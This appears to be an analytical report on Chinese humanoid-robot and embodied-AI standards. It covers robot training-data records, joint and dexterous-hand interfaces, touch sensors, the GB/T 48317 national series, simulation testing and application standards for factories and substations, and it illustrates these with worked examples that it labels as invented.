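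Site operators will also have to follow other standards projects. *多地推进具身智能公共验证训练平台建设* (吴 and 王, 2026) describes a national pilot in Shanghai that plans more than 80 standards for physical and virtual training grounds, robot bodies and parts, and applications. CAICT is developing a sector standard that would rate training grounds on a five-star scale. Ratings would depend on how well general sites serve different industries and robots, and how deeply specialised sites cover one industry.

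### Why one robot's data may not work on another

Robots differ in shape, so the same joint angles can put their hands in different places. Suppose robot A's arm is 55 cm long from shoulder to palm and robot B's is 65 cm. A reaches a cup by stretching its arm out straight. If B copies A's joint angles, its palm ends up 10 cm too far forward and probably knocks the cup over. Differences in fingers, cameras and motors cause further mismatches.

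Liu and colleagues argue that the basic unit of robot data should be a whole episode, in which a particular body attempts a task in a particular scene. The invented record below applies their idea to the cup. It also draws on the Beijing bureau's *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单*, whose requests include gripper data with timestamps and labels for position, task, errors and scene.

| Element | Robot A's record | What goes wrong if it is missing |
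|---|---|---|
| Body | 55 cm arm, five-fingered hand, camera in the head | Nobody can work out where the joint angles put the hand |
| Action | Joint angles, motor commands and finger forces over six seconds | The video shows the cup rising but not how hard the robot gripped |
| Task | Pick up the cup beside the sink and hold it 10 cm above the counter for two seconds | Two laboratories may disagree on whether the attempt succeeded |
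| Scene | Wet glass of 250 g, 55 cm from the shoulder, on a smooth counter | A model can't learn why the robot needed a firmer grip |
| Outcome | The glass slipped after three seconds, the robot tightened its grip, and the lift succeeded | A model may learn the slip as part of a correct lift |

A developer who wants to use this record for robot B can keep the task and scene unchanged, but software has to recalculate the joint angles in the body data for B's longer arm. The developer also needs to test the outcome again, because B might have a two-fingered gripper that can't hold a wet glass.

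The streams within a record also have to match in time and space. If the camera's clock runs 100 milliseconds behind the joints' and the hand moves at half a metre a second, the image shows the hand 5 cm from its position in the joint data. One request on the Beijing bureau's earlier list limits the timing error to 16 milliseconds, or 8 mm at that speed. The record must also give the camera's position relative to the arm, or a user can't work out from the image where the hand should reach for a cup.

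Liu and colleagues propose a "dataset passport" that would describe each episode, explain how its clocks and coordinates align, and record the data's origin, processing, rights, known faults and retirement. Additional standards would specify what to keep for particular abilities, such as the ground's slope and friction for walking, or contact forces and the object's state for handling objects.

The argument that robot data loses meaning without its context is convincing. The paper has less evidence that a common standard would make robots learn better, since it reports no experiment comparing documented and undocumented data. Most of its timing examples come from vehicles and mobile robots. Several of its authors also have a stake in its conclusions, because they are writing the international standard that the paper supports.

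Some developers have avoided the problem in other ways. CAICT describes RDT2, a Tsinghua University model trained on more than 10,000 hours of household recordings made with handheld grippers. The grippers and their cameras matched those on the robots, and the model then worked on different robots without further training. This suggests that a common hand and camera could sometimes help sharing more than a detailed passport. But this approach limits everyone to similar hands, and developers can't use gripper recordings to train a five-fingered hand to turn a key.

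Commercial rivalry also discourages data sharing. Many robot companies run their own data sites and regard their recording methods as a competitive advantage. CAICT says they fear losing control of that knowledge if they share the data. A standard format makes sharing easier but gives reluctant companies little reason to start.

The international project is ISO 26264-1, *Humanoid robot datasets: general requirements*. According to ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, it covers datasets from planning to decommissioning, including their quality, security and privacy. It applies to humanoids with legs or wheels, and to data for both training and testing models. Its project leader, Xiugong Qin, and the head of the working group, Xuan Wu, both work at a Beijing research institute and co-wrote the paper with Liu.

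In June the ISO project was still at the preparatory stage. It still needed a committee draft, wider consultation and final approval, so a finished standard is probably at least a year away. SJ/T 12354 is already in force and covers a similar data life cycle, so Chinese companies may build their systems around it first. If the ISO standard sets different requirements, companies that sell data abroad might have to keep two sets of records.

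### The data working group and the national projects

TC8 added a data working group in July. Its work overlaps with the computing group's, but data also concerns the other groups, since touch recordings depend on the sensors in a hand and recordings from homes raise privacy questions. A separate data group makes sense if it can settle which group writes which standards.

Much of the national work belongs to the AI subcommittee SAC/TC28/SC42. The four projects below are all guiding technical documents, and their statuses come from the list SESEC published earlier this year.

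| Project | Subject | Status in SESEC's list |
|---|---|---|
| 20252044-Z-469 | Technical requirements for embodied large model systems | Open for comment |
| 20252045-Z-469 | Technical requirements for platforms that generate embodied AI data | Open for comment |
| 20252047-Z-469 | Data quality | Drafting (the first part has since come out) |
| 20255546-Z-469 | Guidelines for building data training grounds | Drafting |

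A sector standard on systems for generating embodied AI data is closely related to the second project. SESEC listed it as still under development, with CESI responsible, but MIIT had approved it by 10 November. It appears first among the 274 sector standards in MIIT's Announcement No. 30 (2026), which also includes TC8's five. SESEC listed another CESI standard, on data collection, as awaiting approval.

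Standards for the model chain are much further behind. None of TC8's five November standards deals mainly with inference or deployment. A national series on perception, planning, movement and manipulation takes effect in April 2027, but the only project in SESEC's list that is directly about models is the one on large model systems. One likely reason is that developers still disagree about how to build models. If they switch to a new type, rules written for the old one may no longer apply, although rules for labelling recordings still can. Each maker now largely decides for itself how quickly a robot must respond when a cup slips, or what it should do if it loses its connection to a remote computer, but requirements like these could apply to any design.

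## What does the limbs and components part standardize?

The limbs and components part covers the physical units that make up a robot. According to the official summary, these are the torso, limbs and hands, and modules for actuation, sensing and communication. Actuation modules produce movement, sensing modules measure the robot and its surroundings, and communication modules carry data between the parts. For example, when a robot lifts a glass, this part covers the motor that raises the arm and the fingertip that presses on the glass.

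Two of the five sector standards of 16 November, SJ/T 12356-2026 on joints and SJ/T 12357-2026 on hands, belong in this part by subject. 中金在线 describes both as standards for key components and explains what they unify, but gives no dimensions, voltages, forces or pass marks from either. The figures below therefore come from products or invented examples, not from the standards.

### Modules and interfaces

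Modular development means building a robot from self-contained units with fixed connections between them. A maker can then replace one unit without redesigning its neighbours, and a supplier can sell the same unit to several makers. The idea predates the current humanoid boom. In an undergraduate thesis at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, *机电一体机器人关节模块的开发*, 吕 (2017) criticized most robots for having fixed structures and incompatible control systems, and proposed building different robots from combinations of standard joints.

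An interface is the connection between two units. Its mechanical side includes the bolt positions and the space a part may occupy, and its electrical side includes the voltage, current and connector. The data side is harder to get right. AgiBot's *OmniHand Technical Specifications* (2026) lists a working voltage of 18 to 27 volts and two common data links, CAN-FD and RS485. An arm with a 24-volt supply and a CAN-FD port could power this hand and exchange signals with it, but the arm's software might still be unable to control it, because CAN-FD determines how a message travels but not what its contents mean. For example, the arm might send a finger angle in degrees when the hand expects a percentage of full closure.

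Shanghai's draft group standard *机器人操作运动控制接口规范* (上海市人工智能行业协会, 2025) covers control interfaces of this kind. MIIT has also proposed a sector standard on general requirements for humanoid "interconnection systems", according to 周's *我国拟制定标准推动人形机器人走进更多场景* (2026). It is unclear from the proposed standard's title whether it covers the wiring inside a robot or links between robots, so it may belong to another part of the system.

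Part makers have the most obvious need for common interfaces. Yin Chengxin of the TC8 secretariat told 杨 (2026) that they urgently need shared mechanical and electrical interfaces and performance tests to produce on a large scale. Robot makers would gain a choice of suppliers. EngineAI's founder Zhao Tongyang told 陈 that after nearly a century of development, each car part may have dozens or even more than a hundred established suppliers. A common interface lets a new supplier sell parts for robots already in production, though it can't create established suppliers.

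According to 第一财经, the August draft guideline also covers compatibility certification. Without certification that parts fit as advertised, a buyer might discover only during assembly that the makers of two "compatible" products interpreted the same clause differently.

### What is inside an integrated joint

An integrated electric joint combines a motor, a gearbox, a driver and sensors in one unit. The motor turns fast but with little force, so the gearbox reduces the speed and increases the turning force. The driver controls the current to the motor, and the sensors measure the joint's angle and often its temperature. The module in 吕's thesis had these parts and sensors for orientation and acceleration. Its wires ran through a hole in the centre so that movement would not damage them.

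Humanoids need many such joints. A modern humanoid can have up to 70 degrees of freedom, compared with 6 to 12 in a traditional industrial arm, according to *类人机器人中的电机控制* by the chip maker Texas Instruments (2026). A degree of freedom is one independent way of moving, such as bending an elbow. Each extra degree of freedom tends to require another motor drive, which has to fit into a neck, wrist or ankle. Combining the components in one housing saves space and leaves the robot maker fewer connections to design.

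Buyers compare joints by several quantities, and each can mislead if the test conditions are unclear.

| Quantity | What it measures | How two claims can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Torque | Turning force, in newton-metres (N·m) | One maker gives the peak for a second, another the torque the joint can sustain for hours |
| Precision | How closely the joint reaches and repeats a commanded angle | One maker tests without a load, another with a heavy one |
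| Power density | Mechanical power per kilogram | One maker weighs the whole unit, another leaves out the driver |
| Reliability | Average running time between failures | One maker runs the joint gently, another with repeated shocks |

Suppose a hypothetical joint has a motor that produces 2 N·m at 3,000 turns a minute. Without losses, a 50:1 gearbox would convert this to 100 N·m at 60 turns a minute, but if friction wastes a fifth of the power, 80 N·m remains. Power is torque times speed in radians per second, so the output is 80 × 6.28, or about 500 watts. If the complete joint weighs 2 kg, its power density is about 250 watts per kilogram. A maker who left the 400-gram driver out of the weight could advertise about 310 watts per kilogram for the same joint.

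Torque and precision matter more as the limb gets longer. Holding a 5 kg box 60 cm from the shoulder takes about 29 N·m, not counting the arm's weight. A joint that can produce 40 N·m briefly but only 20 N·m continuously would lift the box and then overheat while holding it. At the same distance, a shoulder error of 0.1° moves the hand by about 1 mm. This hardly affects carrying a box but can stop the robot from inserting a plug.

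### What SJ/T 12356 unifies

SJ/T 12356 is a technical specification for electrically driven integrated joints in humanoids, mainly core joints such as those in the torso and legs. 中金在线 reports that it unifies their interfaces, performance measures and test methods so that companies and laboratories can evaluate products in a comparable and verifiable way. The standard is also meant to support the development of joints with higher precision, closer integration and greater power density.

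It is unclear how far "unifying" the interfaces goes. The standard could specify a few joint sizes, each with its own bolt pattern and connector, so that joints of the same size from different suppliers would be interchangeable. A looser standard could list only the dimensions and electrical data that makers should declare. Buyers could then compare joints more easily but would still need adapters. One size for every joint is unlikely, since a knee carries much more load than a neck.

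Judging by group standards, the test methods may have to cover combined loads on a joint. 中国机电一体化技术应用协会's *机器人一体化关节模组的弯扭耦合试验方法* (2025) is a draft method for testing a joint by bending and twisting it at the same time. A joint that survives each load separately may fail under both. In walking, the hip motor's torque twists the joint while the body's weight bends it sideways.

Another draft, 上海市人工智能行业协会's *一体化关节平均无故障时间测试与评定* (2025), covers how long integrated joints run on average between failures. Its drafters, including the Beijing and Shanghai humanoid centres, surveyed the market in October 2024 and found no standards for integrated joints, according to the association's explanatory note. In February 2025 they mainly discussed the reliability test, the performance tests and the reference operating conditions. Those conditions strongly affect the result, because a joint that lasts for years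 in a waving arm may wear out quickly in a knee.

Joints also have to be much more reliable in a humanoid than in a simple arm, because a humanoid has more of them. Suppose a laboratory runs 20 joints for 1,000 hours each and counts four failures, an average of one per 5,000 joint-hours. If failures occur at a steady rate, a robot with 30 of these joints would have a joint failure about every 167 hours, or roughly every three weeks at eight hours a day. An arm with six would run for about 833 hours between failures.

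A standard test can still miss faults that arise in production or after long use. The glue fault in Robotera's motors affected only a few robots in a batch, so a laboratory that tested one good sample would have passed the design. Robotera's founder Chen Jianyu also told the February meeting that some products work well at first and develop completely unexpected problems after long use. Finding such faults requires checks on each batch and long-term records from working robots, as well as a test of the design.

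### Replacing one supplier's joint with another's

Suppose a robot maker buys knee joints from supplier X, which falls behind on deliveries. Supplier Y sells a joint with the same advertised torque. The table compares the work of switching to Y with and without a common interface, assuming that the interface specifies the dimensions, power supply and messages for this size of joint. All the values are invented.

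| Issue | Before a common interface | After a common interface |
|---|---|---|
| Mounting | X uses eight bolts on an 80 mm circle and Y six on an 86 mm circle, so the maker redesigns the leg | Y's joint fits the existing holes |
| Power | X runs at 48 volts and Y at 24, so the maker adds a converter or a second supply | The joint uses the existing supply and connector |
| Data | X expects angles in degrees and Y in radians, so engineers rewrite the control software | Both use the same units, directions and messages |
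| Torque claim | "120 N·m" means ten seconds for X and one second for Y, so the maker runs its own tests | Both makers report results from the same test |
| Movement | Y's joint has a different weight and friction, so engineers retune the robot's walking | Engineers still have to retune it |

The data mismatch is the most dangerous. If the software sends "30" for a bend of 30 degrees and Y's joint reads it as 30 radians, the command is for nearly five full turns. The knee would hit its mechanical stop at high force unless the driver rejected the command.

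A common interface makes it cheaper to switch joint suppliers because it removes most of the redesign, but some work remains. Two joints can pass the same test and still respond differently when a foot hits the ground. A learned walking model may have adapted to the first joint's friction, and the maker would need to repeat its safety tests after the switch.

### Dexterous hands and SJ/T 12357

A dexterous hand has several jointed fingers that can hold and move objects of different shapes. SJ/T 12357 covers the design, testing, evaluation and delivery of these hands. According to 中金在线, it addresses inconsistent interfaces and inefficient integration of hands into complete robots, and is intended for factories, homes, medical assistance, education and research. Its title mentions embodied AI as well as humanoids, so it probably also applies to hands on wheeled robots or fixed arms.

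Degrees of freedom, the most advertised number for a robot hand, are a poor guide to its ability. 杨's *具身智能还差一“手”* (2026), a report for China Electronics News, found hands on the market with 6 to 42 degrees of freedom. Zhou Chen, chief executive of the hand maker DexRobot, said that 6 is too few for a dexterous hand, 42 is more than needed and about 20 are necessary. Lin Tong of PaXini, another hand maker, warned that too many can make control harder and lower the success rate. The count also needs a definition. AgiBot's OmniHand, for example, has 16 degrees of freedom, but motors directly control only 10 of them.

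Grip ratings have a similar problem. AgiBot gives the five-finger grip force as at least 5 kg, but its specification sheet lists no object or surface with that figure. A hand that presses an object from two sides with 49 newtons each can hold 5 kg if the coefficient of friction, which measures how well surfaces grip each other, is 0.5. If the object is wet and the coefficient falls to 0.2, the same squeeze holds only 2 kg. To produce comparable results, a grip test must fix the object's shape and surface or measure the squeezing force directly.

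Hand makers also disagree about how to move the fingers, and each one 杨 interviewed favours a method their own company sells. Tendon hands pull the fingers with cords. Zhou Chen argues that these hands resemble human hands most closely and offer more power per finger, while Lin Tong says the cords limit their working life. PaXini uses rigid linkages, which Lin considers the best compromise between performance and durability. BrainCo connects its motors directly to the joints. Its partner He Xiyujin says these joints record movement and contact force, which helps train models. Experts told 杨 that the industry would not settle on one method in the next two or three years.

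A standard can leave that choice open and still specify the connection at the wrist. Zhou Chen considers the hardware interface and communication protocol easy to standardize but superficial, because the deeper differences lie in sensing, data and models, where common standards would be premature. He Xiyujin would start with software and data and move to hardware interfaces later, because makers can agree on software more easily. They disagree partly about what counts as software, since a shared command for closing a finger is feasible now but a shared model for folding a shirt is not.

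Common interfaces could save customers more than the price of an adapter, because they would also reduce some of the development time between receiving a hand and getting it to do useful work. He Xiyujin said that for many small firms this time costs as much as the hardware. Zhou Chen doubts that cost is the main obstacle, and compared giving hands away to giving cars to people without drivers. If Zhou is right, SJ/T 12357 will do more to help makers attach hands quickly than to help robots use them.

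Other bodies had already begun comparing hands by performance. 天津市机器人产业协会's *仿人灵巧手智能化操作等级评价* (2025), a group standard from Tianjin, grades how intelligently humanlike hands operate. In the United States, Falco, Van Wyk and Messina, in *Proposed Standard Terminology for Robotic Hands and Associated Performance Metrics (Draft)*, proposed common terms and measures for NIST, the national standards institute. An advantage of performance measures is that the same test can be used for a tendon hand and a linkage hand.

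### Touch, the hard case

Peng Zhihui's claim that nearly 80% of tasks depend strongly on touch covers only tasks that people do well and conventional automation does badly. Peng didn't list the tasks or define strong dependence, and AgiBot sells a hand with touch sensors, so the exact number deserves little weight. The general point is more convincing, because when a worker pushes a plug into a socket, the fingers hide the contacts and the worker feels whether the plug has jammed or clicked into place. Several of the companies that 杨 interviewed also expect touch to be the next breakthrough in robot hands, although they too have products to sell.

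Peng found that a standard technical route is missing, and choosing one is hard because there are at least five main sensor designs, which measure different things.

| Design | How it detects contact | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistive | Pressure changes a material's electrical resistance | Cheap and thin | Readings drift and depend on earlier presses |
| Capacitive | Pressure moves two conducting layers closer together | Sensitive to light contact | Moisture and electrical interference can disturb it |
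| Piezoelectric | A changing force produces an electric charge | Fast enough to catch vibration and slipping | Cannot measure a steady force well |
| Magnetic | Contact moves a magnet in a soft skin above a sensor chip | Can measure sideways as well as downward force | Nearby magnets and steel can disturb it |
| Camera-based | A camera films a soft surface from inside as it deforms | Shows the shape and movement of the contact in detail | Bulky, produces much more data, and the surface wears |

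A single specification can leave out a lot about a touch sensor. The touch version of AgiBot's hand has sensors in the fingertips, palm and back of the hand that measure force in one direction from 0 to 20 newtons, in steps of 0.1 newton, roughly the weight of a 10-gram object. If that direction is straight into the surface, as is usual, the sensors can measure how hard the hand squeezes a glass but cannot directly measure the sideways pull as the glass starts to slip. A sensor with coarser steps that measures force in three directions might be more useful for detecting slip.

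The same test methods can apply to all five designs. For example, a tester could press a probe of fixed size onto each fingertip with a force of 5 newtons, hold it there for ten minutes and release it. A resistive sensor might read 5.0 at first, creep up to 5.6 and still read 0.3 after the release. A piezoelectric sensor might register the first contact correctly, but its reading might then fall towards zero while the probe is still pressing. Other tests could measure how quickly a sensor responds, how accurately it locates the contact and how much its readings change after 100,000 presses. Buyers could use the results to choose a sensor for a task, and makers would not all have to build the same one.

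A common data output is also feasible if it sets a minimum and leaves room for richer data. Each reading could include the force in newtons, its position on the hand, the time and a warning when the force exceeds the sensor's range. A camera-based sensor would have to calculate the force from its images, and a format that allowed only the force would lose other information in those images, such as the shape of an edge under the finger. 中金在线's description of SJ/T 12357 does not mention touch, so it is unclear whether the standard covers any of this. The national standard on environmental perception also addresses sensing, but for the robot as a whole.

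The sensor design itself is a poor thing to standardize now, because no design in the table is best at everything. Choosing one would concentrate orders and probably lower prices, which is the best argument for the standard route Peng wants. But choosing cheap resistive sensors would shut out designs that measure slipping better.

Common units also don't make touch data interchangeable. Zhou Chen said the hardest problem in developing robot hands is transferring the link between human touch and movement to a hand with different sensors and abilities. A developer who replaced a resistive fingertip with a camera-based one could get force readings in newtons from both, but would probably still have to retrain the model that decides how hard to grip.

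## What does the complete machines and systems part standardize?

The complete machines and systems part covers the assembled robot, the software that runs it, and how the hardware and software work together, because a robot built from good joints, hands and sensors can still fall over.

Suppose a robot maker buys a balance sensor, a data link, a computer and ankle motors, and each supplier promises a delay of no more than 25 milliseconds. The sensor takes 15 milliseconds to measure a lean, the link takes 10 to deliver the reading, the computer takes 20 to work out a correction, and the motors take 25 to build up force. Each delay is within the promised limit, but together they delay the correction by 70 milliseconds.

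A standing robot behaves like a pole balanced on end, because gravity tips it faster the further it leans. In a simple model of a robot whose centre of mass is 90 cm above its ankles, a controller tuned to remove a small lean in about half a second can tolerate a total delay of roughly 65 milliseconds. With a delay of 70 milliseconds, the motors are still pushing the robot back after it has passed upright, so it rocks about three times a second, a little further each time, until it falls or takes a step. The maker could buy faster motors or make the controller gentler, but tests of the separate parts can't show which is better. A controller that took twice as long to remove the lean would tolerate about 125 milliseconds, but the robot would recover more slowly from a push.

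The official summary that 夏 and 胡 reported gives no examples of complete machines, system software or hardware-software coordination, but the usual meanings are fairly clear. A complete machine has properties that none of its parts has alone, such as walking speed or running time on one charge. System software includes the operating system, which divides the computer's time between tasks, and the programs that pass messages, record faults and install updates. Coordination covers problems such as a camera program that suddenly needs more computing time and delays the balance controller.

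Robot makers have a practical interest in all three. Yin Chengxin of the TC8 secretariat told 杨 that they focus on integrating hardware and software, on safety certification and on modular assembly to simplify development. Experts interviewed for another China Electronics News article put Chinese firms 1.5 to 3 years behind the foreign leaders in a group of fields that includes hardware-software integration. None of TC8's five November standards deals with the complete machine. The closest published documents are the six national standards that China's market regulator announced in October 2026.

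### The six national standards

Five of the six documents form a series, GB/T 48317, *Technical requirements for humanoid robots*. The sixth, on simulation, is not part of the series. Gasgoo gives the number of Part 2, and Economic Information Daily's *首批人形机器人国家标准发布 越疆参与起草两项标准* (2026) gives those of Parts 4 and 5. The numbers of Parts 1 and 3 below follow from the order of the series. The figures come from Beijing Daily's interview with E Lei, who heads standards work at the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center. The center led the drafting of the part on motion control.

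| Document | Function | Reported requirement or test |
|---|---|---|
| GB/T 48317.1, general rules | Shared terms and an overall framework | Common basis for the other four parts |
| GB/T 48317.2, environmental perception | Sensing and understanding the surroundings | Functions and performance of the perception system |
| GB/T 48317.3, decision and planning | Combining information and choosing what to do | At least 95% accuracy in extracting information and in combining it |
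| GB/T 48317.4, motion control | Moving accurately and keeping stable | Body state updated at least 200 times a second, whole-body movement calculated at least every 20 milliseconds, joint control preferably every millisecond or faster |
| GB/T 48317.5, task operation | Completing a task | One-armed grasping succeeds at least 90% of the time with rigid objects and 85% with soft or fragile ones; preferably moves loads of 15 kg or more |
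| Simulation test platform specification | Testing in a virtual environment | Common platform architecture and test methods |

Beijing Daily illustrates the series with a robot that picks up a cup of water, walks two metres and hands it to someone in a chair. Perception locates the cup and the person, planning puts the steps in order, motion control keeps the robot steady, and task operation concerns whether the person gets the water. A robot can move accurately and still fail the task. For example, if the camera is out of line with the arm by 3 cm, the hand may follow its planned path perfectly but miss the cup.

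The perception standard may also cover touch. Gasgoo reports that the drafters, who included Unitree, UBTech and Xiaomi Robotics, drew on work with camera-based touch sensors. Its account focuses on Daimon Robotics, which specializes in such sensors, so it probably overstates the role of touch in the standard.

CCTV's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026) also reports that the series covers the robot's physical make-up and system architecture. The system architecture, which sets out a robot's units and what passes between them, is the clearest link to the complete machines part.

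### What the figures can and cannot catch

At 200 updates a second, the controller gets a new reading of the robot's joints and posture every 5 milliseconds. Each whole-body calculation spans 20 milliseconds, enough time for four readings and for 20 corrections by a joint that corrects itself every millisecond. E Lei says that a humanoid with fewer than 200 updates a second basically can't move, or moves too awkwardly to work. That is probably truer of two-legged robots than of wheeled ones, which don't have to balance in the same way.

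However, these rates don't limit the total delay. A sensor can send 200 readings a second that are each 50 milliseconds old. The robot with the 70-millisecond delay could meet all three figures and still fall over. E Lei links the 20-millisecond and 1-millisecond limits to the delay between "brain" and joints, and shorter cycles do reduce that delay. But a standard could rule out the fault only if it also limited the time from the start of a lean to the motors' response.

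The whole-body figure also suits some designs better than others, because it limits a distinct, repeated calculation of whole-body movement that a robot run by a vision-language-action model may not perform. E Lei says the standards give early guidance without restricting the variety of technical approaches. The grasping figures are consistent with this, since they apply equally to any hand and any software, but the whole-body limit is less neutral.

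E Lei describes the figures as minimums, and they are low for a buyer. A robot that only just met the 90% figure would fail to pick up 50 of every 500 rigid objects. Failures at different stages also compound. If a robot extracted the right information 95% of the time, combined it correctly 95% of the time and grasped the object 90% of the time, it would complete all three stages in about 81% of attempts. This assumes that errors are independent and that each one ruins the task, which won't always be true, but it shows why a robot can pass every part of the series and still work poorly.

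Hu Zheqi, of the robotics firm Yuequan Bionics, told China Electronics News that completing an action once does not show that a product can run for long. Hu said the requirements for commercial use include continuous operation, recovery from faults, consistency between robots in a batch, easy maintenance and a reasonable cost per task. The published figures cover almost none of these. For example, a 90% success rate could describe a robot that misses one cup in ten and tries again, or one that stops after each miss until a technician restarts it.

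Beijing Daily introduces the 15 kg load and the joint cycle figures with 宜, the word that marks a recommendation in Chinese standards, rather than 应, which marks a requirement. It is less clear whether the walking speeds are requirements. A humanoid without a load should reach at least 1 metre a second on flat ground, and should go no faster than 0.5 metres a second near people. Beijing Daily calls the lower speed both a recommended maximum and a safety red line. At least three parts of the series, those on perception, motion control and task operation, are themselves recommended standards, so even their requirements are voluntary.

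### Testing on a real robot and in simulation

A separate series of seven national standards on test methods for humanoids should settle the test conditions, such as whether the robot has to grasp a dry wooden block or a wet glass among other glasses. Drafting only began on 13 August in Optics Valley, a technology district in Wuhan, according to 证券时报's *人形机器人试验方法系列国家标准编制工作启动* (2026). The standards' subjects include general rules, perception, decision and planning, and motion control, which match parts of GB/T 48317.

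The requirements took about 18 months to go from project approval to publication. At the same pace, the test methods would come out in early 2028, about ten months after the requirements take effect on 1 April 2027.

The simulation platform specification fills some of this gap. Beijing Daily compares the platform to a virtual exam room, where every company's robot is tested in the same scenes under the same rules. For the cup task, the platform could set the cup's weight, the floor's friction and the chair's position, then repeat the attempt thousands of times with small changes.

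The results depend on how closely the virtual robot matches the real one. A simulator that delivered every sensor reading instantly would pass the robot with the 70-millisecond delay. To catch that fault, the platform has to reproduce the delays of the robot's sensors, wiring and motors, which testers should first measure on the real machine.

This specification overlaps with YD/T 6770-2026, the sector standard on benchmark testing, which also covers simulated tests but applies to embodied AI in general. The two could be used together if this specification defines the virtual environment for humanoids and YD/T 6770-2026 defines how to choose tasks and calculate scores.

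### A series older than the system

The requirements series predates the six-part system. The Beijing News' *China's First National Standards for Humanoid Robots Approved for Development* (2025) reported that the series was approved as a set of projects in April 2025, eight months before the ministry set up TC8 and ten months before the February release. The article listed the series' subjects as including perception, decision and planning, motion control, and task execution. The Beijing centre led the work on motion control and co-led the other three.

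The older series, GB/T 48317, divides the field by what a robot does, while TC8's system mostly divides it by what companies make (components, computing and complete machines). Almost everything a robot does involves several of those products. In motion control, for example, the 200 updates a second depend on the body's sensors, which belong to limbs and components. The 20-millisecond calculation is done by the "cerebellum", which belongs to computing. The 1-millisecond cycle describes a joint, which also belongs to limbs and components. Only the walking speed is clearly a property of the complete machine. The decision and planning standard would fit computing at least as well as complete machines and systems, and the general rules fit basic commonality.

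The six parts are better seen as a division of work between committees than as separate subjects. Some overlap is unavoidable, because a rule about how components work together has to mention the components. The overlap becomes a problem if two committees set different values for the same thing. For example, if a standard for robot joints allowed a 2-millisecond control cycle, a supplier could sell joints that meet that standard but not the recommendation in GB/T 48317.4.

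The Standardization Law guards against this by reserving sector standards for requirements that no recommended national standard covers, so TC8 should in principle avoid duplicating the national series. Another safeguard is that some organisations, including Xiong Youjun's Beijing centre, work on both sector and national standards.

### Open interfaces and compatibility certification

E Lei told Beijing Daily that a basic problem the new national standards need to solve is the robot's interfaces, protocols and connections, and compared a standard to a universal screw hole in a car. But the published figures concern performance, and a hand that grasps 90% of objects may still work with only one company's arm. The ministry's June proposal for a separate standard on interconnection systems suggests that the national series leaves much of this work undone.

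The August draft guideline goes further, according to 第一财经, and covers open interface protocols, open hardware descriptions, data-sharing protocols, rules for running open-source communities, and a compatibility certification system. An open interface protocol is a published set of messages that any company can use, such as a request for a robot hand's position. An open hardware description is a file that gives software the robot's dimensions, weights, joint limits and sensor positions. If the file lists a lower leg as 3 kg but the real one weighs 4 kg, a walking program will overestimate how fast the leg swings.

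A data-sharing protocol would set out how companies exchange recordings and on what conditions. Open designs need community rules because they change. If one company can alter a shared hand interface at will, every other company that uses it must adopt the change or stop using the shared version.

Neither 第一财经's editorial nor 周's report on the draft assigns these plans to one of the six parts. Open interfaces and certification would fit best under complete machines and systems, since they determine whether separately developed units work as one robot. Data sharing is closer to computing, and hardware descriptions are closer to limbs and components. The ministry could also put all the plans under basic commonality, because every other part would use them.

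Certification would probably make the most difference to buyers. If ten hand makers and ten arm makers tested every combination, they would need 100 tests. With a reference interface, each product would need only one test, for a total of 20. The test also has to cover timing. A hand can have the right connector and process every message correctly but still respond 50 milliseconds late, and a robot that relies on that response to catch a slipping glass will drop it.

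第一财经 expects common standards to lower costs and speed up the elimination of weaker firms in a field where 116,000 new companies registered in the first half of 2026. Lower costs are likely if large makers take part, but they may not, because a maker with a popular robot can earn more by selling its own hands and software for it than by opening it to competitors. A certificate would pressure such a company only if customers began to ask for it.

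## What does the applications part standardize?

The applications part covers how companies develop, operate and maintain robots in particular settings, according to the official summary. An application standard sets out what the robot must achieve in a setting such as a factory, warehouse or home, how to prepare the site, how to check the results and how to keep the robot working. A product standard, by contrast, describes the machine regardless of where it is used, for example how much it can lift.

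Two international documents on wheeled robots for electrical substations illustrate the difference. *Wheeled, tracked or legged robots*, a notice from the British standards body BSI about an international proposal, lists the robot system's composition, functions, performance, tests, marking, packaging and transport. IEEE 3328, a recommended practice from the engineering association IEEE (2025), also covers functions and performance, but adds inspection methods, acceptance checks, and maintenance and repair. A manufacturer could design a robot from the BSI document, but a grid operator would need IEEE 3328 to put it into service.

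Yin Chengxin of the TC8 secretariat told 杨 that users care most about standards for maintenance, reliability and how well a robot suits its setting. TC8 has not yet published a standard for any particular workplace, judging by 中金在线's account of the five November standards.

### Structured and semi-structured factories

According to 周, the August draft guideline's planned requirements for "structured and semi-structured" factory work would cover humanoids' ability to carry out manufacturing operations and adapt to their surroundings. In robotics, a structured environment is usually one where everything the robot handles is in a known place at a known time. A semi-structured environment has a fixed layout and known tasks, but the details vary. For example, parts may lie loose in a bin, or a worker may leave a trolley in the aisle.

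*开启中国机器人的“作业模式”* (2026), a news report on robots at work, describes a humanoid in a Shenzhen electronics factory that moves circuit boards from a conveyor into a tester. The job is structured if every board arrives in the same position, and semi-structured if the boards vary in angle or model.

Where everything is fixed, a conventional arm can usually do the job faster and more cheaply, so humanoids are easier to justify in semi-structured work. But standards for that work are harder to write, because they have to state how much variation the robot must handle. A test with boards turned by up to 15 degrees is much easier than one with boards in any position. Xinhua adds that reflections and dust can disrupt perception, and that continuous operation strains components and makes heat harder to manage. A test of adaptability might therefore need to specify the lighting and the amount of dust,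 and start only after the robot has worked for several hours and its motors are hot.

### Substations and home appliance factories

In mid-2026 MIIT invited comments on plans for two sector standards for particular workplaces, both described in *Standards Proposed for Humanoid Robots* (Tang, 2026). One covers electrical substations, where operators now rely mainly on wheeled or tracked robots for automated inspection. Wheeled robots can't reach about 30% of the inspection points, likely because of steps, narrow gaps and gauges that a low camera can't see. Tang argues that humanoids could inspect these points because they walk on two legs and can coordinate many joints.

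The substation standard would define terms, set technical specifications in eight areas (Tang does not list them), and regulate the whole deployment process. It would also give the industry common methods for testing and evaluation.

Humanoids are not the only alternative to wheeled robots. *变电站足式机器人巡检技术导则*, a group standard from Guangdong's robotics association (T/GDRA 14-2025), already covers substation inspection by legged robots, including work requirements, task planning and reports. Grid operators may also prefer other machines to humanoids. *国家电网启动近100亿具身智能采购,机器人规模化落地电力场景* (陈, 2026) reports an internal plan by State Grid, China's largest grid operator, to buy about 8,500 robots this year.

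| Robot | Number | Budget (yuan) | Average price (yuan) | Planned work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged | 5,000 | 1.5 billion | 300,000 | Substations and power lines |
| Two-armed | 3,000 | 1.8 billion | 600,000 | Operating substation equipment and handling faults |
| Humanoid | 500 | 2.5 billion | 5 million | Work on live distribution lines and ultra-high-voltage projects |

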